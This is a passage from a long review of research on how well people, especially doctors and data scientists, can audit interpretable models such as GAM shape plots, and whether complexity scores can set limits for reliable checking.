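The pilot studies for the alien experiments provide the most direct evidence here that a shortage of time causes mistakes. When the researchers asked people to respond quickly or set a time limit, accuracy was much lower, because people preferred guessing to leaving a question unanswered. The pilots do not show whether accuracy fell more with complex rule sets than with simple ones, but it probably did, since complex ones take longer to use.

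The choice of participants also matters. Lage and colleagues kept only people who got all three practice questions right in one of two rounds, and dropped six more who took over five minutes on a single question, which left 367 of the 900. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, a conference paper on the same experiments, that they wanted people with a basic competence in logic because they could not give Mechanical Turk workers the training that real users would have. Some of the people they dropped were probably rushing to get paid, but others may have found even simple rules difficult and might have made more mistakes as the rules grew.

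Keeping weaker participants does not always reveal an effect. Slack and colleagues kept 93% of their participants and still saw no clear trend in accuracy for logistic regressions or neural networks. They suspect that some people never understood these tasks. Someone who guesses on every question is right half the time regardless of the model's size, so many guessers can hide a real decline among everyone else.

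Most of these studies tested a narrow range of sizes. Lage and colleagues stopped at 10 lines and 5 chunks, Piltaver and colleagues at 11 leaves, and the Cardiff experiment at three levels. People with enough time may do well throughout that range and still fail on something much larger. The models with complexity budgets described earlier had about 120 components, while the longest rule set about aliens had 10 lines. Extrapolating from one to the other would be risky, even for the same task and the same people.

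Most questions in the alien experiments and the two tree experiments were about one case at a time, so participants could ignore much of the explanation. Size seems to do more harm when people have to understand the whole model, as when the business students compared two models or Piltaver and colleagues' participants looked for exceptions. Lage and colleagues write in the conference paper that future work needs to connect their simple tasks to real ones such as finding errors.

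### Reviewing against the clock

Delay can turn into mistakes when a reviewer has a fixed amount of time. Suppose a reviewer has an hour to verify 90 outputs, or 40 seconds for each, and a check takes exactly 40 seconds when the rules contain one cognitive chunk. With five chunks, each check takes about 24 seconds longer, or 64 seconds, so the reviewer can finish only 56 of the 90 in the hour.

If the reviewer gets 90% of these 56 right and guesses the other 34, the overall accuracy is (0.9 × 56 + 0.5 × 34) ÷ 90, or 75%. With enough time for all 90, the reviewer would have scored 90%. The reviewer can follow the rules as well as before, so an experiment without a time limit would have found no effect on accuracy.

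The loss can be greater when the reviewer is looking for faults. A reviewer who finds 90% of the faults in the items they examine, but never reaches 34 of the 90 items, will find only 56% of all the faults if they are spread evenly. Hurrying to cover every item might give a better or worse result, and none of these experiments measured how quickly accuracy falls as people speed up.

A hospital or company can respond by allowing more time, cutting the number of items or simplifying each one. The alien experiments suggest that removing an intermediate concept saves about as much time as removing five or six lines when reviewers check individual outputs. If reviewers still cannot check everything, they should record which items were not examined so that nobody assumes those items passed.

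More time will not prevent every mistake, because participants did worse on counterfactual questions even with no time limit. A reviewer who wants to know how a prediction would change if a patient did not have asthma can avoid this problem by running the model on the changed case, which also leaves more time to judge whether the result makes medical sense.

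## Whether doctors and data scientists can audit shape plots

Researchers have come closer to testing a real audit with shape plots than with any other type of explanation. In 2020, Hegselmann and colleagues asked doctors to review plots from a model that predicts hospital deaths and decide which ones the model should keep. The doctors read the plots well, but they agreed with each other about which to keep no more than they would have by chance.

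### Twelve doctors and eight plots

The researchers trained a GA2M on records from a Boston hospital. It used data from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in the hospital. To keep the model small enough to review, they gave it only 34 features, the mean and standard deviation of 17 measurements such as heart rate. The final model had 34 functions of one feature and 34 functions of two features. Its AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.872 for a version with 714 features.

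A machine learning researcher and two doctors then picked eight functions for the study, four of one feature and four of two. In each group, two functions followed medical knowledge and two contradicted it. The three found this hard to judge, and agreed to count a function as contradictory only if it clearly contradicted medical knowledge over a relevant range of values.

The reviewers were twelve other doctors from an intensive care department in Münster, Germany. After a ten-minute instruction video, they filled in a paper questionnaire while viewing interactive versions of the plots. These were the main questions about average respiratory rate, in shortened form:

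| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| What is the risk at 37.93 breaths per minute? | Reading a value |
| Which rate gives a risk of −0.154? | Reading the plot in reverse |
| Does the risk increase above 15 breaths per minute? | Understanding a property |
| Is the risk lowest at around 20? | Understanding a property |
| Is the risk lower at 35 than at 30? | Understanding a property |
| Is the risk lowest when the rate is unknown? | Understanding a property |
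| Would you include this function in the model? | The audit decision |
| How certain are you that you understand it? | Confidence |

A doctor could answer the first six questions just by finding the right point on the curve, without knowing what the numbers mean for a patient. The questionnaire gave risks in base-10 log odds, so a value of −0.154 multiplies the odds of death by 0.70. For a patient at the model's base risk of 7.7%, that lowers the risk to about 5.5%.

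The doctors got 91% of the reading questions right, and most of their errors came from rounding or from reading a neighboring bin. They judged 83% of the statements about properties correctly, with specialists scoring 89% and residents 78%. Guessing on these yes-or-no questions would give about 50%, so if the doctors guessed whenever they did not know the answer, they knew it about two-thirds of the time.

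The median certainty rating was "Certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Hegselmann and colleagues concluded that doctors can interpret these functions and feel confident doing so, but warned that some doctors may overestimate their understanding.

### Agreement at chance

The doctors' agreement on whether to include each function was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). This is the most important result for auditing, because auditors must decide which functions to keep or remove. Although these doctors mostly read the plots correctly, they would have approved different models from the same plots.

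Hegselmann and colleagues did not report how often the doctors rejected the four contrary functions, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. The doctors' low agreement still gives a rough idea of how accurate they could have been. If half the functions were faulty and each doctor independently had the same chance of making the right decision, alpha would be about 0.64 at 90% accuracy and about 0.17 at 70%. Even the top of the reported interval corresponds to only about 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

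The researchers had expected low agreement and attributed it to different standards of clinical validity. Some doctors kept many functions and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only functions that matched their medical knowledge.

Different standards could produce the observed alpha, but most of the doctors might then have approved functions they knew to be contrary to medical knowledge. Suppose all twelve doctors recognized the same four of the eight functions as contrary, but lenient doctors kept all eight and strict doctors kept only the other four. With six doctors of each kind, alpha would be about 0.28, well above the reported interval. With ten lenient doctors and two strict ones, it would be about 0.02.

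The questionnaire may have contributed to the disagreement. Doctors had to say whether they would include each function for predicting deaths in the hospital, but the questionnaire didn't specify how the predictions would be used. This matters because a term that is right for one purpose can be dangerous for another, as the asthma rule showed. The study was also small, with only eight functions and doctors from one department.

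### Comments about complexity

Hegselmann and colleagues also concluded that interpretability depends on how complex the functions are. The evidence for this is largely the doctors' written comments. Doctors complained in seven comments about risks that fluctuated with small changes in a feature, and in another seven about two-feature plots with weak signals and no sharp borders. In five comments, they praised linear relationships as easy to interpret.

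The doctors' measured accuracy was about the same for functions of one feature as for functions of two. On the reading questions, they had the most trouble with one-feature plots of a standard deviation. The study included only two functions of each type, so it could easily have missed a real effect of complexity. The researchers also did not relate accuracy to a measure of complexity such as the number of kinks. The comments are reasonable evidence that complicated plots feel harder, but they don't show that doctors audit those plots less accurately.

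### Agreeing on criteria first

A hospital could try to reduce disagreement by having reviewers agree on a standard before they start. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, with a team of two senior physicians and the model's developer. Their model, an EBM, predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it.

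The team agreed on four possible problems in advance, then spent four hours discussing all 85 functions together. A function could have more than one problem.

| Problem | Functions with it | Removed because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces disparities in health care | 0 | 0 |
| Contains an artifact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Cannot be interpreted | 17 | 10 |

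The team flagged 33 functions and removed 18. The most convincing finding involved a blood-clotting test. Histograms next to the plots showed that the measurements had changed in 2019, and the team traced this to a new procedure. Five functions had learned patterns from the old measurements that would not hold for future patients. An outsider could have read the same plots correctly and still not known about the procedure.

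Nobody knew beforehand which functions were faulty, so the number of faults the team missed is unknown. Hegselmann and colleagues report that the team tended to construct explanations for functions without clear evidence and relied more on the model when a function was harder to interpret. Both habits could lead reviewers to miss faults. The team also struggled to decide which flagged functions were bad enough to remove, and the researchers expected that different reviewers would often disagree even with agreed criteria.

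The model's AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680 after the review, but this is weak evidence that the physicians had found faults. The model had scored 0.681 before the developers added five two-feature functions, and the team removed all five as uninterpretable. Their removal probably accounts for the gain, and the team's decisions about the other 80 functions made little difference to the AUC.

### What a correct reading can miss

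A reviewer can read every plot correctly and still reach different conclusions about the data depending on which algorithm fitted the GAM. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several algorithms on ten datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, covers criminal defendants in Florida and whether they reoffended. Three GAMs had almost the same AUC on it, between 0.742 and 0.745, but race had almost no effect in one model's plots and a strong effect in another's. The plots also disagreed about length of stay, which had no effect in one model but steeply increased risk in another.

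The GAM with the flat race plot came from an algorithm that favors the most informative features. Chang and colleagues warn that such a model can learn racial bias through other features correlated with race. This weakens the earlier argument that a court can check for racial bias by reading a list of features, because the list doesn't show whether any of them are proxies for race.

The algorithm also affects whether reviewers can see a fault in the data. In a set of intensive care records, doctors had usually not measured how well healthier patients took up oxygen, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. An EBM showed a sharp drop in risk at 332, which could alert a reviewer. A GAM made of smooth curves could not represent the drop, so a developer who chose it because its plot had fewer kinks would have hidden the fault. The smooth GAM also underestimated the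 risk of other patients with values near 332.

Jagged plots can also cause false alarms. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the EBM still learned an abrupt jump at 225. On the real data, it had shown a dip near the same value, which the researchers think occurred because doctors treated patients more aggressively above that threshold. A reviewer who sees a jump may need to refit the model with another algorithm, or look at the data, before deciding what caused it.

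Correlated features also make shape plots harder to audit, because one plot may make sense only alongside others. Zhang and colleagues show that if some function of one feature equals a sum of functions of other features, adding a multiple of it to the first feature's plot in a GAM and subtracting the same total from the other features' plots changes the plots but leaves every prediction the same.

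Hegselmann and colleagues encountered this problem in 2020 with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness by adding up scores for eye opening, speech and movement. Their model had functions for the separate scores and for the total. The table uses invented slopes, in log odds per point, to show two ways a model could use the same patient's scores.

| Feature | Patient's score | Slope in model A | Contribution in A | Slope in model B | Contribution in B |
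|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye opening | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Speech | 4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Movement | 6 | −0.2 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| Sum | | | −2.6 | | −2.6 |

The two models make identical predictions for every patient, but three of model B's plots suggest that more responsive patients have a higher risk of death. A reviewer who removed the movement function because it looked like an obvious mistake would lower this patient's log odds by 1.8 and make model B's predictions worse than model A's.

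Reviewers can avoid this by reading the four plots together, but then they lose some of the benefit of a model that comes in separate parts. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several equally accurate models instead of one. The experts could then see which shapes depend on an arbitrary choice, but they would have more to read.

### Data scientists and faulty data

Data scientists might do better than doctors, since they know how models go wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a GAM with its plots, and five used a different model of similar accuracy with SHAP attributions.

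The researchers built several faults into the data and asked a question about each affected feature. They gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

| Fault | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Federal employees split among three duplicate categories | 1 |
| Education recorded in two redundant features | 3 |
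| Weekly working hours sorted into arbitrary bins | 3 |

Together, the participants noticed 11 of a possible 44 faults (25%). This is low given that the questions pointed them to the right features and any expression of doubt counted as noticing a fault. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One GAM user saw the spike at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

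They did better on two broader problems. Ten recognized that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today, and eight recognized that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

This study is the most direct evidence here on whether experts find faults using shape plots, but it has serious limits. The results combine GAM and SHAP users, so the hit rate for shape plots alone could be higher or lower than 25%. The study also had no comparable set of questions about sound features, so it provides no false-alarm rate.

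Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw displays in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. GAM users read their displays more accurately than SHAP users and reported lower cognitive load.

People who saw the rearranged displays were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests they noticed something was wrong. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as everyone else, and few people in any group said they were suspicious. Across the survey, about two-thirds gave better-than-neutral ratings. The ordinary displays came from models trained on the faulty data, so approving those models wasn't clearly right either.

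The survey also suggests that people can read a plot without knowing what it represents. Fewer than 2% of participants accurately explained the vertical axis of the shape plots or the similar SHAP plots, and another 7.5% gave a partly accurate explanation. The standard was demanding, since repeating the axis title did not count, but nearly half showed no understanding of the axis.

Participants who read the displays more accurately and those with more experience gave lower deployment ratings. This goes against the worry that understanding an explanation makes people trust the model too much. But it is only a correlation, and careful readers may be more skeptical in general.

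### Experts exploring and editing models

Two studies of interactive tools help explain how experts can understand a plot and still leave a fault in place. In the first, Hohman, Head and colleagues (*Gamut*, 2019) watched 12 professional data scientists explore GAMs with a tool of the same name, which showed shape plots alongside charts of how each feature contributed to individual predictions. All 12 answered every question, including their own.

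In the Gamut study, Hohman and colleagues noticed that participants were eager to rationalize explanations without first questioning whether the explanations were correct. The physicians who reviewed the readmission model later described the same tendency in themselves. The Gamut study contained no planted faults, so it cannot show how often this tendency misled participants. A reviewer could guard against it by writing down the expected shape of each plot before seeing the plot. Hohman and colleagues asked participants to form hypotheses beforehand but did not test whether this made them more critical.

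The second study, *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), presented GAM Changer, a tool for editing shape functions directly. A physician on the team used it on a model that predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F and dipped between 103°F and 104°F. The physician knew of no physiological reason for the peak and removed it. The dip might have reflected delayed treatment and made sick children look healthier than they were, so the physician flattened it.

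The team also edited the pneumonia model that contained the asthma rule. They set the effect of asthma to zero and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had been similar to that of people about 30 years younger. These cases show that a physician and machine learning researchers working together can find suspicious shapes and change them. As in the original asthma case, the reviewers belonged to the research team and nobody knew how many faults there were to find.

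Seven data scientists from outside the team tried GAM Changer on a model of whether borrowers would repay a loan. The predicted chance of repayment rose as a borrower's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, which looks odd, as more debt should make repayment harder. Five participants thought the pattern made sense because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of them raised the scores anyway. One wanted a curve that never rose with debt, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the rise but smoothed small bumps in the curve, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts before raising any scores.

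This supports Hegselmann and colleagues' 2020 explanation of the doctors' disagreement. The participants read the curve the same way but disagreed about what the model ought to do. Better plots would not have settled that disagreement. The organization using the model would have to decide, for example, whether the model may give people without debt a lower score if the data support it.

Wang and colleagues measured how usable the tool was, not whether people's edits were right. Participants gave it the highest possible rating for enjoyment, but one worried that anybody could use it to add any relationship they wanted. The tool records every edit and shows its effect on accuracy for different groups, which makes a bad edit easier to find and undo. Experts still edit models this way. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), for example,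 describes rewriting the shape functions in a model of ground movement during earthquakes to match physical knowledge.

### The missing experiment

A search of arXiv in late 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which experts looked for planted faults in shape plots, but it would have missed work published only in medical journals. The closest match, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), planted flaws in several types of clinical model, including EBMs, and had a language model, rather than experts, look for them by querying the models without seeing inside them.

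In eight of the models, the researchers had reversed the effect of one feature. The language model found seven of these flaws in all three attempts and missed the eighth every time. It found both of the flaws in EBMs, one of which reversed the effect of age on the risk of death.

Researchers could use the same kind of flaw to test doctors by showing them a mix of plots from altered and sound EBMs, telling them what the model is for, and asking which functions to remove. Scoring the answers against the known flaws would give the hit rate and false-alarm rate that existing studies lack. Varying the number of kinks in the plots would also show whether complexity makes doctors miss faults.

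## Whether a complexity score can set a limit for reliable checking

Developers who want to keep explanations checkable need a numerical limit on complexity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* suggests counting nonzero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees, and describes these counts as "quantifiable bounds on the cognitive effort" of understanding a model. But the experiments that best support complexity scores did not test whether staying under such a bound makes reviewers reliable.

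### What a limit would have to guarantee

A complexity score C is a limit for reliable checking if, for every explanation that scores C or less, reviewers reach a stated hit rate and stay under a stated false-alarm rate. For example, a hospital might require its doctors to flag at least 90% of faulty shape plots and no more than 10% of sound ones, and ask whether keeping plots to some maximum number of kinks would guarantee this. The hospital would also have to specify who the doctors are, how long they have and what they know about the model's purpose.

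The word "every" makes this a strong claim. Doctors could average 90% on simple plots while catching 95% of the faults in most of them and only 30% in a few. The hospital would then be wrong to treat a low complexity score as a guarantee that doctors can reliably check any particular plot.

A limit would be easier to find if reviewers' accuracy had a natural breaking point. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), a paper about analyzing data through chat interfaces, proposes a formula that has one:

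overload = m − v − W, or zero if that is negative

Here m is the number of items a person needs in order to reason correctly, v is the number visible on the screen, and W is the capacity of working memory, about four chunks. A person who needs ten items and can see four has an overload of 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. The paper suggests the probability of an error is roughly 1 − e^(−λ × overload), where λ is a positive constant. Under this formula, overload causes no errors until working memory is full, after which errors rise quickly.

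The paper calls the error formula a hypothesis, and the formula's predictions depend heavily on λ. With an overload of two, the chance of error is 18% if λ is 0.1 and 63% if λ is 0.5. If accuracy instead declines gradually, the hospital can still set C where the hit rate drops below 90%, but another hospital that accepts 80% will need a different limit.

### Why a strong correlation is not enough

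A correlation between kinks and hit rate shows how closely the results follow a line, but the hospital needs to know the hit rate itself. Suppose the hit rate falls in a straight line from 60% for plots with no kinks to 20% for plots with twenty. The correlation is perfect, yet no limit on kinks achieves a 90% hit rate. If the hit rate falls in a straight line from 99% to 95% instead, the correlation is still perfect, and every plot in the range meets the 90% requirement.

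Setting a limit also requires knowing how far individual plots fall from the line. Kruschel and colleagues' formula can illustrate this, although it predicts perceived effort rather than hit rates. Suppose a developer wants every plot to have an average effort rating of 5 or less, the middle of the study's nine-point scale. The formula gives 4.89 for nine kinks and 5.03 for ten, so the limit seems to be nine.

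But the formula's predictions typically missed the average ratings by about 0.6 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a developer who wants no more than one in forty plots at the limit to have an average rating above 5 has to leave a margin of 1.2 points. This lowers the limit from nine kinks to three, even though the formula explains 86.4% of the variance.

### How averaging raises the fit

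The 86.4% describes how well the formula predicts ratings averaged over at least 12 people. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between people, so the formula explains a larger share of the variation in averaged ratings than it would in individual ratings.

Suppose that plots truly differ in difficulty with a variance of 1, and that a single person's rating adds noise with a variance of 4. Averaging n ratings divides the noise variance by n. A perfect proxy, one that gives each plot's true difficulty, therefore explains this share of the variance:

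1 ÷ (1 + 4/n)

| Ratings averaged per plot | Variance explained by a perfect proxy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 12 | 75% |
| 100 | 96% |

The proxy is the same in every row. Averages are the right measure of how demanding a plot is for people in general. But a hospital may have only one doctor or a team of three reviewing a model, and an average may not describe them well.

The error figures that Kruschel and colleagues report imply that the average ratings had a variance of about 2.7. The kink formula would explain about 65% of the variance in single ratings if those ratings typically differed from a plot's true average by one point, and about 37% if they differed by two. The paired choices are more direct evidence about individuals, and the kink count matched the participant's choice about three-quarters of the time.

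Averaging can also make a proxy look worse than it is. If the typical difference were two points, noise left in the averages would account for nearly all of the formula's error. The kink count would then measure almost perfectly how demanding people find a plot on average, and the margin in the previous example could be much smaller.

Two other features of the study probably raised the fit. First, Kruschel and colleagues chose the final five metrics from 25 partly by their correlations with perceived complexity, then measured the fit on the same 144 plots. Second, they had selected those plots to cover a wide range. A developer will often compare similar plots. If those plots differed only half as much in predicted effort and the errors stayed the same size, the formula would explain about 61% of the variance.

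The kink count may still be a good measure of perceived effort. The larger problem with using it to set a limit is that participants rated their own effort on plots with no feature names. Even if the count predicted those ratings perfectly, it could only set a limit on how demanding an unlabeled plot feels.

Abdul and colleagues' equation for reading time explains 34% of the variance, which is not comparable with the other study's much higher figure because the equation predicts individual people's times rather than averages. If the whole 34% came from differences between displays, and the rest from variation between people, averaging over the about eleven people who saw each display would raise it to about 85%. The true figure would be lower, since the equation also uses each person's age and recall accuracy. Still, averaging could explain much of the apparent gap between the two studies.

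A more serious problem with basing a limit on the equation is that the original regression has a negative coefficient for visual chunks when the number of graphs is held fixed. For example, two displays might each have four curved graphs, with 12 chunks in total in the first and 16 in the second. The original regression predicts that people will read the second display 25% faster, while the simplified equation predicts that they will take 17% longer. Because these predictions go in opposite directions, neither gives a developer a sound basis for limiting the bends in each curve.

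### A simple plot that is wrong

Too little potassium in the blood can be as dangerous as too much. A sound shape plot for potassium therefore falls and then rises, which gives it one kink and a predicted effort of 2.68. If a model instead learned a smooth line that only rises, patients with dangerously low potassium would appear safest. That plot would have no kinks and a predicted effort of 1.72, the lowest the formula can give.

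The faulty plot scores better than the sound one. That alone does not rule out a limit, because a complexity score is meant to show whether people could find a fault, and most intensive care doctors would find this one. But they might miss a similar line in a plot for a test they rarely order, and that plot would have the same score.

A plot with no kinks passes any limit on the number of kinks. If reviewers often miss faults in such plots, no limit based on kinks can guarantee a high hit rate. The same argument applies to any score that ignores what the reviewer knows. Limiting the number of coefficients does not help either, because even a two-term model can have the wrong sign on one coefficient.

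Someone who favors limits can reply that the guarantee should cover only faults that reviewers know enough to recognize. This restriction is reasonable and separates complexity from knowledge. It also means that a hospital can't use a complexity score to certify an explanation without also finding out what its reviewers know.

It may have to find out how well they read charts, too. *Beyond Literacy* (2026) tried to predict whether people would interpret a chart correctly before they saw it, using their traits as well as the difficulty of the question. One of its measures comes from the Rasch model, a standard way of analyzing tests, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and the item's difficulty:

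P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A reader whose ability equals a plot's difficulty has a 50% chance of reading it correctly. The chance rises to 88% when the reader's ability is two units above the difficulty, and to 95% at about 2.9 units. If reviewers behave this way, each has a different limit, and a single limit for a whole hospital has to be set for the weakest reviewer.

### Getting every plot right

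Limiting the complexity of each plot does not limit how many plots a reviewer must check. The mortality model that Hegselmann and colleagues built for their 2020 study with doctors had 68 functions, each with its own plot. If a reviewer judges each plot correctly 95% of the time, and errors on different plots are independent, the chance of judging all 68 correctly is 0.95^68, or about 3%.

| Number of plots | Chance that all judgments are correct | Expected number of errors |
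|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 13 | 51% | 0.65 |
| 34 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 68 | 3% | 3.4 |

The reviewer would need to be right 99% of the time on each plot to have even a 50% chance of reviewing all 68 plots correctly. A 95% chance would require 99.92% accuracy on each plot.

A perfect review is a strict standard, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed fault. If three of the 68 plots are faulty, the same reviewer has an 86% chance of finding all three, and will also flag about three sound plots. A team could then discuss the six or so flagged plots and restore the sound ones. These odds are much better than the 3% chance of a perfect review, but they assume a hit rate of 95%, and no study of expert reviewers has found one that high.

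Errors are unlikely to be independent. A doctor who misunderstands log odds may misjudge many plots in the same way, while one who knows the subject well may misjudge none. This clustering raises the chance of a perfect review. It also makes a second opinion less useful, because two doctors who lack the same knowledge will miss the same faults. If two reviewers each missed 5% of faults independently, only 0.25% of faults would get past both.

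People may also get worse during a long review. *Beyond Literacy* found that accuracy changed during the sessions on some types of question but stayed about the same on others, and suggests that fatigue or fading attention affects some kinds of interpretation more than others. A limit calibrated on the first ten plots of a session might therefore be too high for the last ten.

Hegselmann and colleagues limited the number of plots in their readmission model so that the team could inspect it in a reasonable amount of time. They allowed at most 80 functions of one feature and 20 of two features. The team spent four hours reviewing 85 functions, or just under three minutes each. At that pace, reviewing one function for each of the 1,423 features in the data would have taken 67 hours.

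The limit did not clearly reduce accuracy. AUC was 0.652 with all 1,423 features and 0.681 with 80. On a second measure, which gives more weight to finding the few patients who were readmitted, the smaller model did slightly worse (0.130 compared with 0.151), but scores varied between versions of the data by more than this difference.

This is a sensible use of a number, because the researchers could estimate how long a review would take, but it does not show that 80 functions are few enough to check reliably. They also judged, without testing it, that a logistic regression with 130 features would take about as much effort to inspect as their model with up to 100 functions.

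### A test of scores on fraud reviewers

We can ask of feature attribution scores, as of kink counts, whether they predict anything about the people who use them. A large experiment from April 2026 suggests that the standard scores do not. For *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on card fraud, credit, income and the health of pregnant women.

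The experiment compared eight versions of Shapley values. A Shapley value measures how much the model's output changes when a feature becomes known, averaged over the combinations of other features that could already be known. The software that calculates it has to fill in the unknown features, and the eight versions fill them in differently. For the same case, one version may attribute most of a risk score to one feature, while another spreads it over many.

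For each case, participants saw the details and the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing.

The table lists the versions from most to least sparse, where a sparser version concentrates its attributions on fewer features. The accuracy and confidence columns give odds ratios compared with no explanation, so 1.00 means no difference. The clarity column compares each version with the average for all explanations.

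| Version | What replaces an unknown feature | Average sparsity rank | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with chosen model outputs | 2.15 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Zero baseline | Zero | 3.97 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average | 4.39 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from real cases | 4.40 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
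| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature | 4.98 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with a target output | 5.17 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Uniform | Random values from the feature's range | 5.25 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Conditional | Values from similar cases | 5.68 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

No version significantly improved accuracy, but three (conditional, counterfactual and mean baseline) substantially raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, which is too strong for versions such as uniform, whose odds ratio was 1.02. Still, more confidence without a measurable gain in accuracy is worrying, because a confident reviewer has less reason to check again.

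The accuracy results are consistent with modest effects in either direction. For the zero baseline, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.71 to 1.52. Someone who would be right 80% of the time without an explanation could therefore be right from 74% to 86% of the time with one.

Accuracy depended far more on how wrong the model was. Participants did much worse on cases where its risk score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). They may have followed the score when it was wrong, or these cases may have been hard for both people and the model. Either way, the explanations did not make people reliably better at judging cases.

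### Which way the sparsity result points

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then tested whether standard scores for explanations, including sparsity, predicted clarity and confidence. None was positively associated with either. They report that sparsity was negatively associated with confidence, and conclude that this contradicts the assumption that simpler explanations are easier to understand.

That conclusion depends on whether a higher sparsity score means a more or less sparse explanation. Sparsity here is the sum of the absolute attributions divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If one feature has an attribution of 1 and the rest have 0, the score is 1. If four features have attributions of 1 each and the rest have 0, it is 4 ÷ √4, or 2. A lower score therefore means a sparser explanation.

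If they used this number unchanged in their analysis, a negative association means that people were more confident with sparser explanations, the opposite of their interpretation. If they reversed it first, so that higher meant sparser, their interpretation is right. They do not say which they did, so the result on confidence should not count for or against simplicity.

Participants rated the two sparsest versions, filtered conditional and zero baseline, as the most confusing. A developer who chose the version with the best sparsity score would therefore have chosen one that people found unclear. There were only eight versions, and they differed in much more than sparsity, so the ratings do not show that sparse explanations cause confusion.

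The experiment cannot show how the amount of material affects reviewers, because every chart had four bars. A sparse attribution appeared as one long bar and three short ones, and a dense one as four bars of similar length. The participants also had to judge individual cases rather than find faults in the model.

### Questions that are hard for computers

A limit could also be based on how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) proved which questions about generalized additive models (GAMs) an algorithm can always answer in time that grows moderately with model size, and which are hard in the worst case. For the hard questions, no known algorithm avoids very rapid growth in worst-case running time as models get larger.

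One of their questions is whether a feature is redundant, meaning that it can never change a yes-or-no output. Suppose a model adds three contributions and outputs "yes" if the total is at least 5. The first feature contributes 0 or 3, the second 0 or 5, and the third 0 or 1. Without the third, the possible totals are 0, 3, 5 and 8. Adding 1 gives 1, 4, 6 and 9, which leaves the output the same in every case, so the third feature is redundant. If the threshold were 4, adding 1 to a total of 3 would change the output from "no" to "yes".

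A reviewer cannot see this in the third feature's plot, which shows the same clear effect in both cases. Somebody has to compare the threshold with combinations of the other features. With 30 such features, there are more than 500 million combinations to consider for each feature. Algorithms can skip many of them, but Bassan and colleagues prove that the general problem is hard whenever features take discrete values, even when the shape functions are smooth curves.

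The results depend on the question, the type of shape function and the values that features can take:

| Question about a yes-or-no GAM | Each feature has a short fixed list of values | Continuous features, smooth curves | Continuous features, neural networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features settle the output, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that could change the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
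| Is this feature redundant? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| What are the Shapley values for the output? | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Checking whether a feature is redundant is easy when the curves are smooth and the features are continuous, because the contributions can take any value within their range. Some combination will fall close enough to the threshold for any real effect of the feature to change the prediction, so an algorithm only has to check whether the feature's function is zero everywhere.

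For smooth curves or short lists of values, Shapley values are easy to compute if the model outputs a number, but hard if it outputs yes or no. The plots are the same in both cases and only the final threshold differs, so a complexity score computed from the plots alone would miss what makes the computation easy or hard.

These theorems provide very little evidence about how well people check models. Bassan and colleagues did not study human readers or analyze the task of reading a shape plot. A question that is easy in their sense can still be too much work for a person, such as adding up 4,000 contributions, while a hard one can be trivial if the model has only three features. The theorems also concern the worst case, and the model a reviewer is checking may be much more manageable.

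Complexity scores help to decide what to ask of a reviewer. Nobody should expect a doctor to judge by eye whether a combination of 30 features could ever change a decision. Software can answer some of these questions exactly, and Bassan and colleagues point out that two common steps, sorting continuous features into bins and rounding the model's coefficients, make this easier. Reviewers could then spend their time judging whether the answer makes sense.

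### Screening out hopeless cases

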